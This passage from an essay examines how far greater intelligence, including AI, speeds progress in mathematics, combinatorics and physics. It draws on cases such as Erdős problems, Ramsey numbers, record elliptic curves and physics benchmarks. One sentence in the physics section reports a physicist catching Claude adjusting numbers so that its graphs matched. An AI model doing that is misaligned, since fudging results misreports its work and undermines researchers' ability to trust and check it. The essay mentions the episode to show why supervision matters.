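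Reading is a much tighter bottleneck. The Riemann proof comes to about 250,000 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, and reading it at 20 pages a day would take 34 years. Nobody is likely to try, because Alpöge expects much shorter versions soon. People have also begun to explain the proof to one another. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it.

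AI may also be able to help with this work. A system that can find a proof can also look for a shorter one, write an introduction or answer a student's questions. Claude wrote up its August result as a paper without being asked. AI could also build theory, by working out which definitions make many separate results follow from one idea. So far there is much less evidence of this than of problem-solving. A good test would be whether mathematicians who learned the Riemann proof from an AI explanation could use its ideas to prove something new.

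How much this bottleneck slows progress also depends on what we count as progress. If the goal is human understanding, some of the work can never be automated, because people have to do the understanding themselves. Better explanations can speed this up but not replace it. But AI systems can build on proofs that no person has read, so human reading speed sets no limit if the goal is a growing stock of reliable theorems.

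Choosing questions may remain a human task for longer. Buzzard told Roytburg that machines are "abysmal" at it, and that their questions are boring, obviously true or obviously false. He points out that the great problems are named after the people who posed them, not those who solved them. Lean can check whether a statement follows from the axioms, but not whether it is interesting. If Mukunda is right that AI needs fast and clear feedback, its choice of questions should improve more slowly than its proofs.

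The August result is an early sign that machines can do more than answer the question they are given. Claude failed at its task but identified something else it had found along the way as worth pursuing, which is how mathematicians often make discoveries. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Axios that the result showed AI was capable of "interesting mathematical research", not just of solving specific problems that people give it.

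## How far does intelligence go in combinatorics and in searches for mathematical objects?

Combinatorics is the mathematics of arranging and counting separate objects, such as guests at a table or the lines of a network. A typical question is whether an arrangement with a certain property exists. Many of these problems have far less theory behind them than the Riemann hypothesis does. Mathematicians attack them both by looking for an idea that settles every case at once and by searching through the cases, whose number usually grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Extra intelligence should help a lot with finding the idea and much less with the search.

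### Ramsey numbers

A party of six people always includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Ge, Jayasooriya and colleagues (2022), in *Study of Exoo's Lower Bound for Ramsey number R(5,5)*, use this fact to introduce the much harder problem of finding R(5,5). This is the smallest number of guests that guarantees five mutual acquaintances or five mutual strangers, and nobody knows its value.

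For groups of three, a short argument makes the search unnecessary. Suppose each guest is a point, and a line joins every pair, red if they know each other and blue if they don't. Six points have 15 lines, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, ways to colour them. But each point has five lines, so at least three of them have the same colour, say red. If a red line joins any two of the three points at the other ends of these lines, it completes a red triangle. Otherwise, those three points form a blue triangle.

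No such short argument is known for R(5,5). A network of 43 points has 903 lines and 2⁹⁰³ possible colourings, or about 7 × 10²⁷¹. Counting colourings that differ only in how the points are labelled as one still leaves at least 10²¹⁹. A computer that had checked a billion billion colourings every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵.

Ideas can still narrow the range of possible values for R(5,5). *A Formal Proof of R(4,5)=25* (2024) confirms that 25 is the smallest number of points that forces either four points joined entirely in one colour or five in the other. Suppose a network has no five points joined entirely in one colour. If one of its points had 25 red lines, the 25 points at their far ends would include either five joined in blue, which is ruled out, or four joined in red, which would make five with the original point. Each point therefore has at most 24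 red lines and, by the same argument, at most 24 blue ones. The network has at most 49 points, so R(5,5) is at most 50.

Getting below 50 has taken much more work. Angeltveit and McKay lowered the upper bound from 49 to 48 in *R(5,5) ≤ 48* (2017). They then combined linear programming with computer checks of many cases to lower it to 46 in *R(5,5) ≤ 46* (2024). *An exact value for the Ramsey number R(K₅, K₅−e)* still cited 46 as the upper bound in February 2026.

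The lower bound has been 43 since 1989, when Geoffrey Exoo found a colouring of 42 points with no single-coloured group of five. Angeltveit and McKay explain that most mathematicians think 43 is the answer, because long computer searches for a suitable colouring of 43 points have failed. If they are right, no searcher could find one, however intelligent, and the remaining task would be to prove that none exists.

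The mathematician Paul Erdős told a story about Ramsey numbers, which his colleague Joel Spencer recorded. If powerful aliens threatened to destroy the Earth unless we told them R(5,5), Erdős said, we should put all our computers and mathematicians to work on finding it, but if they demanded R(6,6), we should try to destroy the aliens. R(6,6) is at least 102, and joining every pair of points in a network of 102 points takes 5,151 lines.

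Erdős also had an argument that is most useful where searching is hopeless. If the lines between 11 points are coloured at random with two colours, each of the 462 groups of five points has a 1 in 512 chance that all its lines are the same colour. The average number of single-coloured groups is therefore 462/512, which is less than one, so at least one colouring has none. This proves that a suitable colouring exists without finding it. For groups of five the result is poor, since Exoo's colouring has 42 points. But the same argument shows that R(100,100) is more than 2⁵⁰, about a million billion, and no computer could store a network that large.

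### The unit-distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of the right scale has slightly more than n such pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the number of pairs is always below n^1.01, or n to any other fixed power above 1, once n is large enough. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model.

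The model's idea came from algebraic number theory. Mathematicians can treat a grid as a number system by writing the point (a, b) as a + bi, where i² = −1. The model instead used a sequence of ever larger number systems. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, explain why this works. Each system forms a regular grid in a high-dimensional space, where each point has f coordinates and each coordinate is a position in a plane. Number theory shows that many steps between grid points have length exactly 1 in every coordinate. If we take the grid points inside a box and keep only one coordinate of each, we get points in a plane, and each of those steps between them becomes a unit distance.

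Both totals grow exponentially with f, but the number of pairs can grow faster. For example, 100^f points and 110^f pairs would mean about n^1.02 pairs for n points, however large n became. In the version Alon and colleagues give, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Any fixed excess refutes the conjecture, though, and mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

Many excellent mathematicians had missed this. One of the co-authors, Will Sawin, points out that any single number system gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that a sequence of them would do better. Another, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found the idea "very scary" because the calculations are hard to follow. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, lists four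 things a person would have needed: time to spend on the problem, a serious desire to disprove something Erdős believed, belief that this kind of construction could work, and knowledge of the relevant theory. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, one in 10,000 would meet all four.

Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group of suitable experts would have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the AI's proof, but the experts had no reason to form such a group. She attributes the model's advantage more to breadth and persistence than to depth.

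Timothy Gowers suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find by considering the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the list takes k yes-or-no choices to specify, and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possible lists. The hint "look for a counterexample" might count as one choice, although it counts for more when everyone believes the conjecture.

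On this view, finding an idea is also a search, and an exponential one. Trying a thousand times as many lists of hints gets a solver only about ten choices further. But a more intelligent solver may need fewer hints or guess the likely ones sooner, which helps much more than extra computing when k is large. Gowers guesses that the unit-distance proof needs fairly few hints, fewer than Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem about distances.

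He also bet that AI's progress in mathematics would not soon reach a plateau. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis six months later supports his prediction, although Alpöge supplied some of the most important hints.

The disproof also helped the field. A complete version takes only a few pages, unlike the Riemann proof. Four mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether we now understand discrete geometry better. Deep number theory evidently matters there more than people suspected, but the disproof introduced no powerful new geometric tools, whereas a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

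### How many Erdős problems can AI solve?

Erdős posed thousands of problems, some trivial and some very deep. In August 2026, Bloom's website listed 565 as solved and 652 as open. These lists make combinatorics and number theory unusually good fields for counting AI's failures as well as its successes.

Early counts of the Erdős problems solved by AI were misleading because many of the "open" problems had forgotten solutions. On Christmas morning 2025, two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced that GPT-5.2 had solved problem 333. Within hours another user found that Erdős had resolved it in 1977. Their next attempt, on problem 728, succeeded. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, AI had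 helped to get about 100 problems marked as solved by February 2026, mostly by finding old papers.

Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database that includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, because the successes alone gave a misleading impression. The success rate was only 1% to 2%, and most of the solved problems were easier ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

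Larger tests followed. In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) described AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. It tried 353 statements of Erdős problems and 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of whole-number sequences. In August, *OEIS Open* (2026) tested newer general-purpose models on the same 492 conjectures, at a similar cost. In September, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures that Bloom had chosen as the most difficult and interesting.

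| Test in 2026 | System | Conjectures tried | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems written in Lean, May | AlphaProof Nexus | 353 | 2.5% |
| Whole-number sequences, May | AlphaProof Nexus | 492 | 9% |
| Whole-number sequences, August | Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | 30% |
| Hardest Erdős problems, September | GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 3% |
| Hardest Erdős problems, September | Four other models | 68 | 0% |

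The same system resolved 2.5% of one list of problems and 9% of another, so the choice of problems clearly affects the result. The two tests on the sequences are more informative about returns to ability, because they used the same problems and the share resolved more than tripled within three months. But the setups differed, so better models may not explain the whole improvement.

AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine of the 353 Erdős statements, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these nine belong to only seven problems, and they count four of those as unambiguously resolved. An earlier Google DeepMind project reported 13 results from 700 supposedly open problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that this ratio is not a success rate, because nine of the 13 were old solutions and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were open.

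Adamczewski and Bloom's test allowed each model one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and up to 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two problems. Further attempts with larger budgets raised the total to five and the cost from about $20,000 to more than $220,000. Some of that money was spent solving the same problems again. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on one problem in all six attempts and on another in all four, whereas 172 attempts on 56 other problems all failed. So most of these problems were either well within the model's reach or well beyond it, and more attempts helped with only a few. The test may understate what the model can do, because a correct argument doesn't count unless the model translates it into Lean.

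One of the five problems was solved by an idea after searches had stalled. In 1931, aged 18, Erdős asked how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if no two different groups of them have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 qualify, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also qualify and have a smaller maximum. Doubling each time makes the largest number half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had got it down to about 22% of 2ⁿ, and Erdős conjectured that it could not fall below some fixed percentage. GPT-6 Astra proved that there is no such limit, so the percentage can be as small as we like if n is large enough. Its proof doesn't give a value of n, much as Erdős's random colouring doesn't produce an actual colouring.

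The September scores were soon out of date. In October, OpenAI released a large batch of results that solved many of the 68 conjectures at once, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 15 open problems in three days, according to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves 15 mathematical conjectures in 3 days*, but neither count includes the failures.

### Searching for record-breaking objects

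In some problems, the goal is to find a better example rather than a proof. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program that builds such examples. Another program scores the results, and AlphaEvolve keeps the best versions. On more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. For example, it found a way to arrange 593 equal spheres in 11-dimensional space so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The previous record was 592.

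The 75% could reflect a limit in AlphaEvolve's ability or in the mathematics, since nobody can beat a known example that is already the best possible. R(5,5) may be such a case. A failed search for a suitable colouring of 43 points doesn't show whether the searcher was too weak or the colouring doesn't exist.

The same question arises outside combinatorics, in searches for elliptic curves. These curves have equations like y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions where x and y are whole numbers or fractions. One solution is (3, 5), because 25 = 27 − 2. The line that just touches the curve at that point meets it again at (1.29, 0.383), which is another solution, and repeating such steps produces infinitely many more. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to generate its solutions in this way. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether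 there is a highest possible rank.

| Date | Highest known rank (at least) | Who found the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 28 | Noam Elkies |
| 2024 | 29 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| 20 August 2026 | 30 | Claude, with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell |
| 23 August 2026 | 31 | Claude, with Alpöge and Howell |
| October 2026 | 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

Bischoff reports in *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and Howell used a fairly simple prompt. But all the new curves came from a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. He found a surface that can be cut into slices, each of which is an elliptic curve. The slices of a well-chosen surface all inherit several independent starting points, so a searcher only needs to find a slice with unusually many more. Without the surface, the search would almost certainly fail. Elkies's surface was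 the only useful one for decades, until Li began to find others in August.

According to Quanta Magazine, the race shows AI's current limits. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* listed a curve of rank 30 as an open problem and expressed the hope that if an AI found one, it would do so through a useful new idea. Instead, AI mostly got further with an old idea. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the three known curves of rank at least 32, had half expected some unpublished general method to produce a new record every week, but none appeared. Li estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves. They have found thousands of rank 30 or 31 but only those three of rank at least 32, so each further increase in rank may require vastly more searching.

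Quanta is right that we can learn little from this kind of progress about whether AI can invent a new method. Slow progress beyond rank 32 wouldn't prove that AI lacks ideas either, because there may be very few curves of higher rank to find. A probabilistic model by Jennifer Park, Bjorn Poonen, John Voight and Wood predicts that only finitely many curves have a rank above 21. If so, there is a highest rank, and the record must eventually stop rising however intelligent the searchers are.

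### Are returns lower in combinatorics?

AI looked weak in combinatorics at first, but the weakness did not last. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the only problem that the models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both failed to solve was combinatorial. It asked for the fewest rectangular tiles needed to cover a 2025 by 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square bare in each row and column. An obvious arrangement uses 4,048 tiles, but a cleverer one uses 2,112. Most of the human contestants failed too. Ten months later, AI disproved the unit-distance conjecture.

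By spring 2026, combinatorics seemed to be one of the areas of mathematics where AI did best. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that AlphaProof Nexus succeeded mostly in combinatorics, optimisation and number theory, where Lean's library is well developed and problems split into manageable parts. In May, Daniel Litt wrote that AI had had minimal impact on his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry. AI's successes in theory-heavy mathematics came later that year.

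The low percentages for Erdős problems are therefore poor evidence of low returns. They partly reflect better record-keeping. Litt says many people in his field work on long research programmes rather than separate problems, which leaves fewer lists on which an AI system can visibly fail. A list of open problems also gets harder as AI solves the easier ones. Suppose a model solves 100 of 1,000 open problems, a success rate of 10%. A better model could have solved 150 of the original 1,000, but only 50 of those are still open, so it solves 50 of the remaining 900 and its success rate is only 5.6%.

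Combinatorics does seem to have low returns to intelligence in finding exact values and breaking records by search. A proof that R(5,5) is 43 must rule out every colouring of 43 points. If a short argument can do that, an intelligent enough mathematician or machine could find it and skip most of the search. But some true statements may have no short proof, and if this is one of them, extra intelligence can help only by making the computation smaller.

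## What can more intelligence add in physics when data are scarce?

A sound proof is enough to establish a theorem, but a physical theory must also agree with nature, which even a flawless calculation can't guarantee. How much intelligence helps in physics therefore depends on the kind of work. Calculating what an accepted theory predicts is much like pure mathematics, so the returns to intelligence could be high. Extra intelligence may add little to choosing between rival theories if no measurement distinguishes them. A cleverer instrument design can bring better data, but only after somebody has paid for the instrument, built it and run it.

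### Calculation within accepted theories

AI's early results in theoretical physics needed a lot of help. In 2025 Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at Vanderbilt University, asked GPT-5 Pro to find symmetries he had recently discovered in the equations for how a black hole responds to tides. It failed at first, but after he gave it an easier version of the problem, without the black hole, it found the symmetries within about half an hour. Lupsasca could tell which hint would help because he already knew the answer.

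A new result followed in February 2026, on the scattering amplitudes of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use these amplitudes to calculate how likely each interaction is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that one type of gluon interaction, which many physicists had expected never to occur, can occur under specific conditions. Lupsasca and three other physicists worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons. GPT-5.2 simplified their answers and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula in about 12 hours, and the physicists verified it. People had chosen the problem and calculated the cases from which the model generalised.

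Supervision mattered in longer projects too. Early in 2026 Matthew Schwartz, a particle theorist at Harvard, spent two weeks guiding Claude through a calculation that he would have expected to take about a year. He caught Claude adjusting numbers to make its graphs match. Most physics calculations have no automatic check like Lean, which rejects false steps in formal proofs.

The largest result was close to pure mathematics. As the physics blogger 4gravitons (2026) recounts in *Yang-Mills Exists*, OpenAI announced a proof in October 2026 that the quantum version of Yang-Mills theory exists as a consistent mathematical object. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954, and physicists had used such theories for decades to describe the strong force without a proof. The result settled half of a Millennium problem, but the other half, about the masses of the particles,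 stayed open.

A committee chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross examined the proof. Its statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, but not whether the theorem is the one OpenAI announced. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was really Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work the construction relied on. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes a wider set of claims, including one about completing the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. The committee had not yet assessed the rest of the material when it released that statement.

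The proof fills 1,147 pages, and physicists see it as confirming what they had already assumed, according to *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The proof solved a famous problem but did not change the theory's predictions, so physics gained less from it than mathematics did, at least at first.

### Fifty unpublished problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides a better measure of everyday calculation. It contains 50 problems from specialists, who had worked out the answers but not published them. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day, and experts in neighbouring fields much longer. One problem is to calculate when a certain kind of black hole reaches a turning point in how it releases information. The solver must find a paper about a similar object in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, and write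 a program that solves them without failing at the points where they diverge.

GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without internet access, it and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 92%, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the literature. A cheaper open model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 54% with internet access and 50% without.

Models improved so quickly that the test was out of date before its release. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that leading models solved about 60% of the problems in September, and that Astra at first seemed to solve nearly 90% of the finished set. When the physicists showed Astra the human solutions to the problems it had missed, it responded that the solutions were wrong, and in most cases they were. Suvrat Raju, who coordinated the test,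 has no plans for a second version. "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do," he said.

That is a limit of the test, which can't record scores above 100%, and not a limit on the returns to intelligence. Older physics tests also understated what AI could do. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked experts to check the questions, the official answers and the grading. Most of the supposed AI errors they examined were faults in the tests. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of one well-known exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

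Physicists are already using this ability. Kagan-Kans describes one who spent a year and 500 pages on the core calculations of his doctoral thesis, and Claude reproduced them in 10 hours. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas, who gets a free subscription from OpenAI, now has Astra check one of his old papers each day, and it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them. According to 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), submissions of new papers in high-energy theory rose by about 30% in a year, while annual growth had never exceeded 8% in the previous two decades.

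More papers do not necessarily mean faster progress. Chandra and colleagues wrote in October that AI agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They asked contributors to publish their most important results rather than put them in their test, so most of its problems only extend known techniques. They also point out that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, asked the right question about it and turned that question into mathematics. By Amdahl's law, if those other stages took half the time, instant calculation would at most double the pace of research.

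Sometimes the best physicists avoid the obvious calculation. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, gives the example of Robert Laughlin, who in 1983 explained a strange electrical effect in thin layers of material at low temperatures. A direct calculation would have meant tracking more interacting electrons than any computer could handle. Laughlin instead guessed a formula for their collective state with the right symmetry, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. Choosing what to ignore is harder to test than calculation, but it does not always require new data, so AI's weakness at it may be a limit of present models rather than of what intelligence can do.

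### When several laws fit the same measurements

Suppose someone drops a ball from a tower and measures how far it has fallen after one, two and three seconds. Here t is the time in seconds, and the table gives rounded distances in metres, ignoring air resistance.

| Proposed law | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5t² | 5 | 20 | 45 | 80 |
| 5t² + t(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) | 5 | 20 | 45 | 104 |
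| 5t² − t(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) | 5 | 20 | 45 | 56 |

All three laws fit the measurements perfectly, and so do infinitely many others, because we can multiply the extra term by any number. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Someone who had only the first three measurements could not rule out the odd laws by logic alone, however intelligent they were, but they could do it by timing one more second, which takes little intelligence.

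Most people would correctly choose 5t² because it is simplest, but the simplest formula is not always right. Newton's physics gives a moving object of mass m and speed v an energy of ½mv², while Einstein's formula is more complicated. For a rifle bullet at one kilometre per second, the two formulas differ by less than one part in 100 billion, so anyone who had measured only bullets would have had good reason to prefer Newton's, which is wrong. At half the speed of light, Einstein's formula gives an energy 24% higher, so a measurement at that speed would show which is right.

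Quantum gravity, the attempt to combine Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics, has this problem in an extreme form. Physicists expect its characteristic effects to become strong at collision energies about 10¹⁵ times those of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful existing accelerator. A ring that reached such energies with the LHC's magnets would be about 2,500 light years around.

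AI can still propose theories when data are scarce. On 25 November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page quantum theory of gravity. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory*, reports that Chandrasekaran developed several of its calculations and proofs with Astra, using about 400 million tokens over several months, and that physicists disagreed about whether the theory worked. They may be able to settle whether its mathematics is consistent, but a consistent theory can still be false. If AI produces a hundred consistent theories, physicists will have no better way to tell which of them, if any, is true.

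Extra intelligence can still help, because consistency rules out many candidate theories. Better calculation can also change what existing measurements imply. For years, the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, seemed to disagree with the Standard Model, and some physicists hoped this was a sign of unknown particles. In 2025 theorists adopted a new prediction, based on better computer calculations, and the disagreement largely disappeared.

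### Amodei and "That Alien Message"

Amodei gives particle physics as an example of a field in which even a superintelligence would be short of data. Yudkowsky had argued nearly the opposite in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. In it, humans with an average IQ of 140 receive pictures from another universe, encoded in blinking stars and arriving years apart. They work out the other universe's physics from very few pictures because they have so long to think about each one.

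Yudkowsky concludes that scientists use only a small part of the information in their observations. He claims that by the third frame of a webcam video of a falling apple, an ideal reasoner would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation. The arithmetic behind this claim is correct, though limited in what it shows. One yes-or-no observation can rule out half the possible theories, so 1,000 observations could pick out one theory from 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and a single webcam picture contains far more than 1,000 bits.

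But an observation can only help us choose between theories if they predict different things. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes the path of a falling apple by roughly one part in a billion, while a webcam image has only about a thousand rows of pixels. Newton's theory and Einstein's therefore predict the same video, and no number of frames can show which is right. Yudkowsky concedes something like this when he says that general relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". His claim is about thinking of the right theory, while Amodei's is about choosing between existing theories.

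Yudkowsky's view has some historical support. Einstein arrived at special relativity in 1905 largely by thinking about a conflict between the known laws of motion and electromagnetism, without any measurements of the energy of very fast objects. Astronomers had also known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity explained the excess in 1915, so important evidence for the theory had been available for 56 years, and a better thinker might have explained it sooner.

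The same evidence also shows how hard it can be to choose between theories. Some astronomers explained Mercury's motion by an unseen planet. Another proposed in 1894 that gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2, which fitted the orbit equally well. Einstein's theory had no number he could adjust to fit Mercury, and a careful reasoner would have counted that in its favor. But most physicists became convinced only after 1919, when astronomers measured how the Sun bends starlight during an eclipse.

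Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner also has unlimited computing power, which no machine will have. But a real AI would start with a century of physics rather than three frames of video. Researchers could test his claim by training a model only on texts from before 1905 and seeing whether it discovers relativity. Keeping every hint of later physics out of the data would be hard, but success would show that a lack of thought, rather than a lack of evidence, had been holding physics back.

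Amodei's example holds up better for particle physics today. The Standard Model agrees with nearly everything that accelerators have measured, and many of the proposed replacements differ from it only at energies nobody can reach. The existing data contain almost no information about which of these replacements is right. A cleverer analysis may still find evidence that people have missed if the competing theories predict different results within the existing data.

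### Unused information in existing data

Some major discoveries have gone unnoticed in archives for years. In 2007 astronomers found the first fast radio burst, an intense flash from far outside our galaxy, in telescope recordings from 2001. In 2017 Google researchers used a neural network to find an eighth planet around the star Kepler-90 in old telescope data.

Forecasts for the LHC give a rough idea of how much extra data better analysis can substitute for. Physicists want to observe pairs of Higgs bosons because these would show how the Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass, interacts with itself. In 2019, physicists at the collider's two largest experiments expected that all the data from the upgraded LHC would reveal such pairs at about four standard deviations, short of the five required for a discovery. By 2025 they expected more than seven from the same amount of data,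 mainly because of better analysis, including machine learning. The significance of a signal grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so the improvement was equivalent to collecting about (7/4)² ≈ 3 times as much data.

Mark Thomson, who in 2026 became head of CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, expects more of this. He compares the likely advances in particle physics to AI's success in predicting protein structures, in a newspaper report reproduced in Slashdot's *CERN's Mark Thomson*. He has an interest in sounding optimistic about his own laboratory, but the improved forecast for Higgs pairs gives his view some support.

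However, a more intelligent analyst can't study data that were never saved. At the LHC, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second, and filters keep only a few thousand of these events each second because the detectors produce more data than computers can store. If the filters discard an unexpected kind of event, it can't be recovered. Better AI filters could keep more of the interesting events, but only from future collisions. Nobody knows how much the saved data could still reveal.

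### How quickly could a better collider be built?

When the existing data run out, physicists need a new machine. The table gives the plans for the main circular colliders as of 2025.

| Machine | Estimated cost | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade of the LHC to produce more collisions | about 1 billion Swiss francs | 2030 |
| Future Circular Collider at CERN, electron stage | 15 billion Swiss francs | late 2040s |
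| Circular Electron Positron Collider, China | 36 billion yuan (about $5 billion) | mid-2030s, but now delayed |
| Future Circular Collider, proton stage | about 15 billion euros (2019 estimate) | 2070s |

The delay in China came from a decision about money. The government left the collider out of its plan for 2026 to 2030, and the project's supporters hoped to apply again in 2030. In Europe, CERN planned to ask its member states for a decision around 2028 and start construction in the early 2030s. It would spread the 15 billion francs over about 15 years, and its entire annual budget is somewhat more than a billion francs. A perfect design would not get the machine built much sooner unless it made the machine cheaper or led governments to pay faster.

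Other parts of the schedule depend more on ingenuity. The proton stage needs magnets nearly twice as strong as the LHC's, and nobody can yet make them reliably in large numbers. AI could help design the magnets and their materials, but engineers would still have to make and test each prototype. AI could also prevent mistakes. In September 2008, nine days after protons first circled the LHC, a faulty electrical connection damaged the machine and stopped it for 14 months.

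Setting up equipment may also take less time. Walter Copan of the Colorado School of Mines told Physics Today that AI control systems now handle laser experiments that used to take graduate students months to set up, and help shape accelerator beams. But digging a 91-kilometre tunnel takes years, and so does running the collider. Halving the random error in a measurement requires four times as many collisions, and extra intelligence can't supply them.

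A cleverer engineer might design a collider that doesn't need a long tunnel. In 2019 physicists at Berkeley used a laser and a tube of plasma to accelerate electrons to 7.8 billion electronvolts within 20 centimetres. The conventional equipment proposed for a straight-line collider would need about 250 metres to reach the same energy. No one has yet connected enough plasma stages, with dense enough beams, to make a useful collider. If AI could solve that problem, it would save more time than it could by improving every step of the existing plan.

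Machines can already suggest designs that people missed. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonatan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a search algorithm to design detectors for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding black holes produce. The best designs would let astronomers observe up to 50 times the volume of space that the leading human design would. These detectors exist only on paper, but if one were built, a little computing could lead to much more data.

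### Why faster computers did not replace particle physicists

Jones, drawing on Hall (2025), uses particle physics as an example of a field where people kept much of the important work after computers transformed parts of it. In the 1960s, laboratories employed staff to look through photographs of particle tracks. Computers now do this work billions of times over, but a 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had more than 5,000 authors. Faster analysis made bigger experiments worthwhile, and these needed people to design detectors, write software and argue about the results.

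Hall's example may not apply to AI, which can also write the software and join in the argument. The share of work left to humans should therefore shrink, but it will shrink more slowly for installing cables underground than for analysing the data.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, offer a broader explanation of why AI helps some fields more than others. They divide research into four stages: asking a question, finding an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. In their model, a field's productivity is the product of its productivity at each stage, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. Their model is more optimistic than Jones's, in which gains at one stage soon level off, but a stage where AI adds nothing still holds the field back.

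They argue that AI helps most when it has a huge number of possibilities to search, a clear goal and plenty of data to learn from. Biologists who design proteins have all three. Theorists looking for a theory of quantum gravity have the huge number of possibilities, but little agreement on what success would look like and almost no data. Agrawal and colleagues call physics "anomaly-sparse", meaning that researchers seldom observe anything that contradicts their theories. New questions often start from such anomalies, so a shortage of them leaves both people and machines with less to explain.

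In March 2026 they expected AI to take on tasks in theoretical physics slowly, but within seven months it could do nearly all the specialist calculations in Raju's test. They also assume, rather than show, that human judgement will stay hard for AI to match for about a decade. Their doubts that AI can produce revolutionary ideas have held up better so far.

Physics is not always poorer in data than biology. The LHC has recorded far more data than most biologists will ever have. Its physicists still lack unexpected results, because nearly all of those collisions look as the Standard Model predicts. A more intelligent analyst could find an unexpected result that people have overlooked, but if the collisions contain none, physicists will have to look somewhere else.

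## How much faster could biology and medicine go?

Biologists, unlike particle physicists, usually have plenty of surprising results, but those results come slowly. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies of people take years. The results are also hard to interpret, because thousands of other processes go on in the body at the same time. Amodei, who has worked in biology, accepts this and still thinks that more intelligence would speed up biology enormously.

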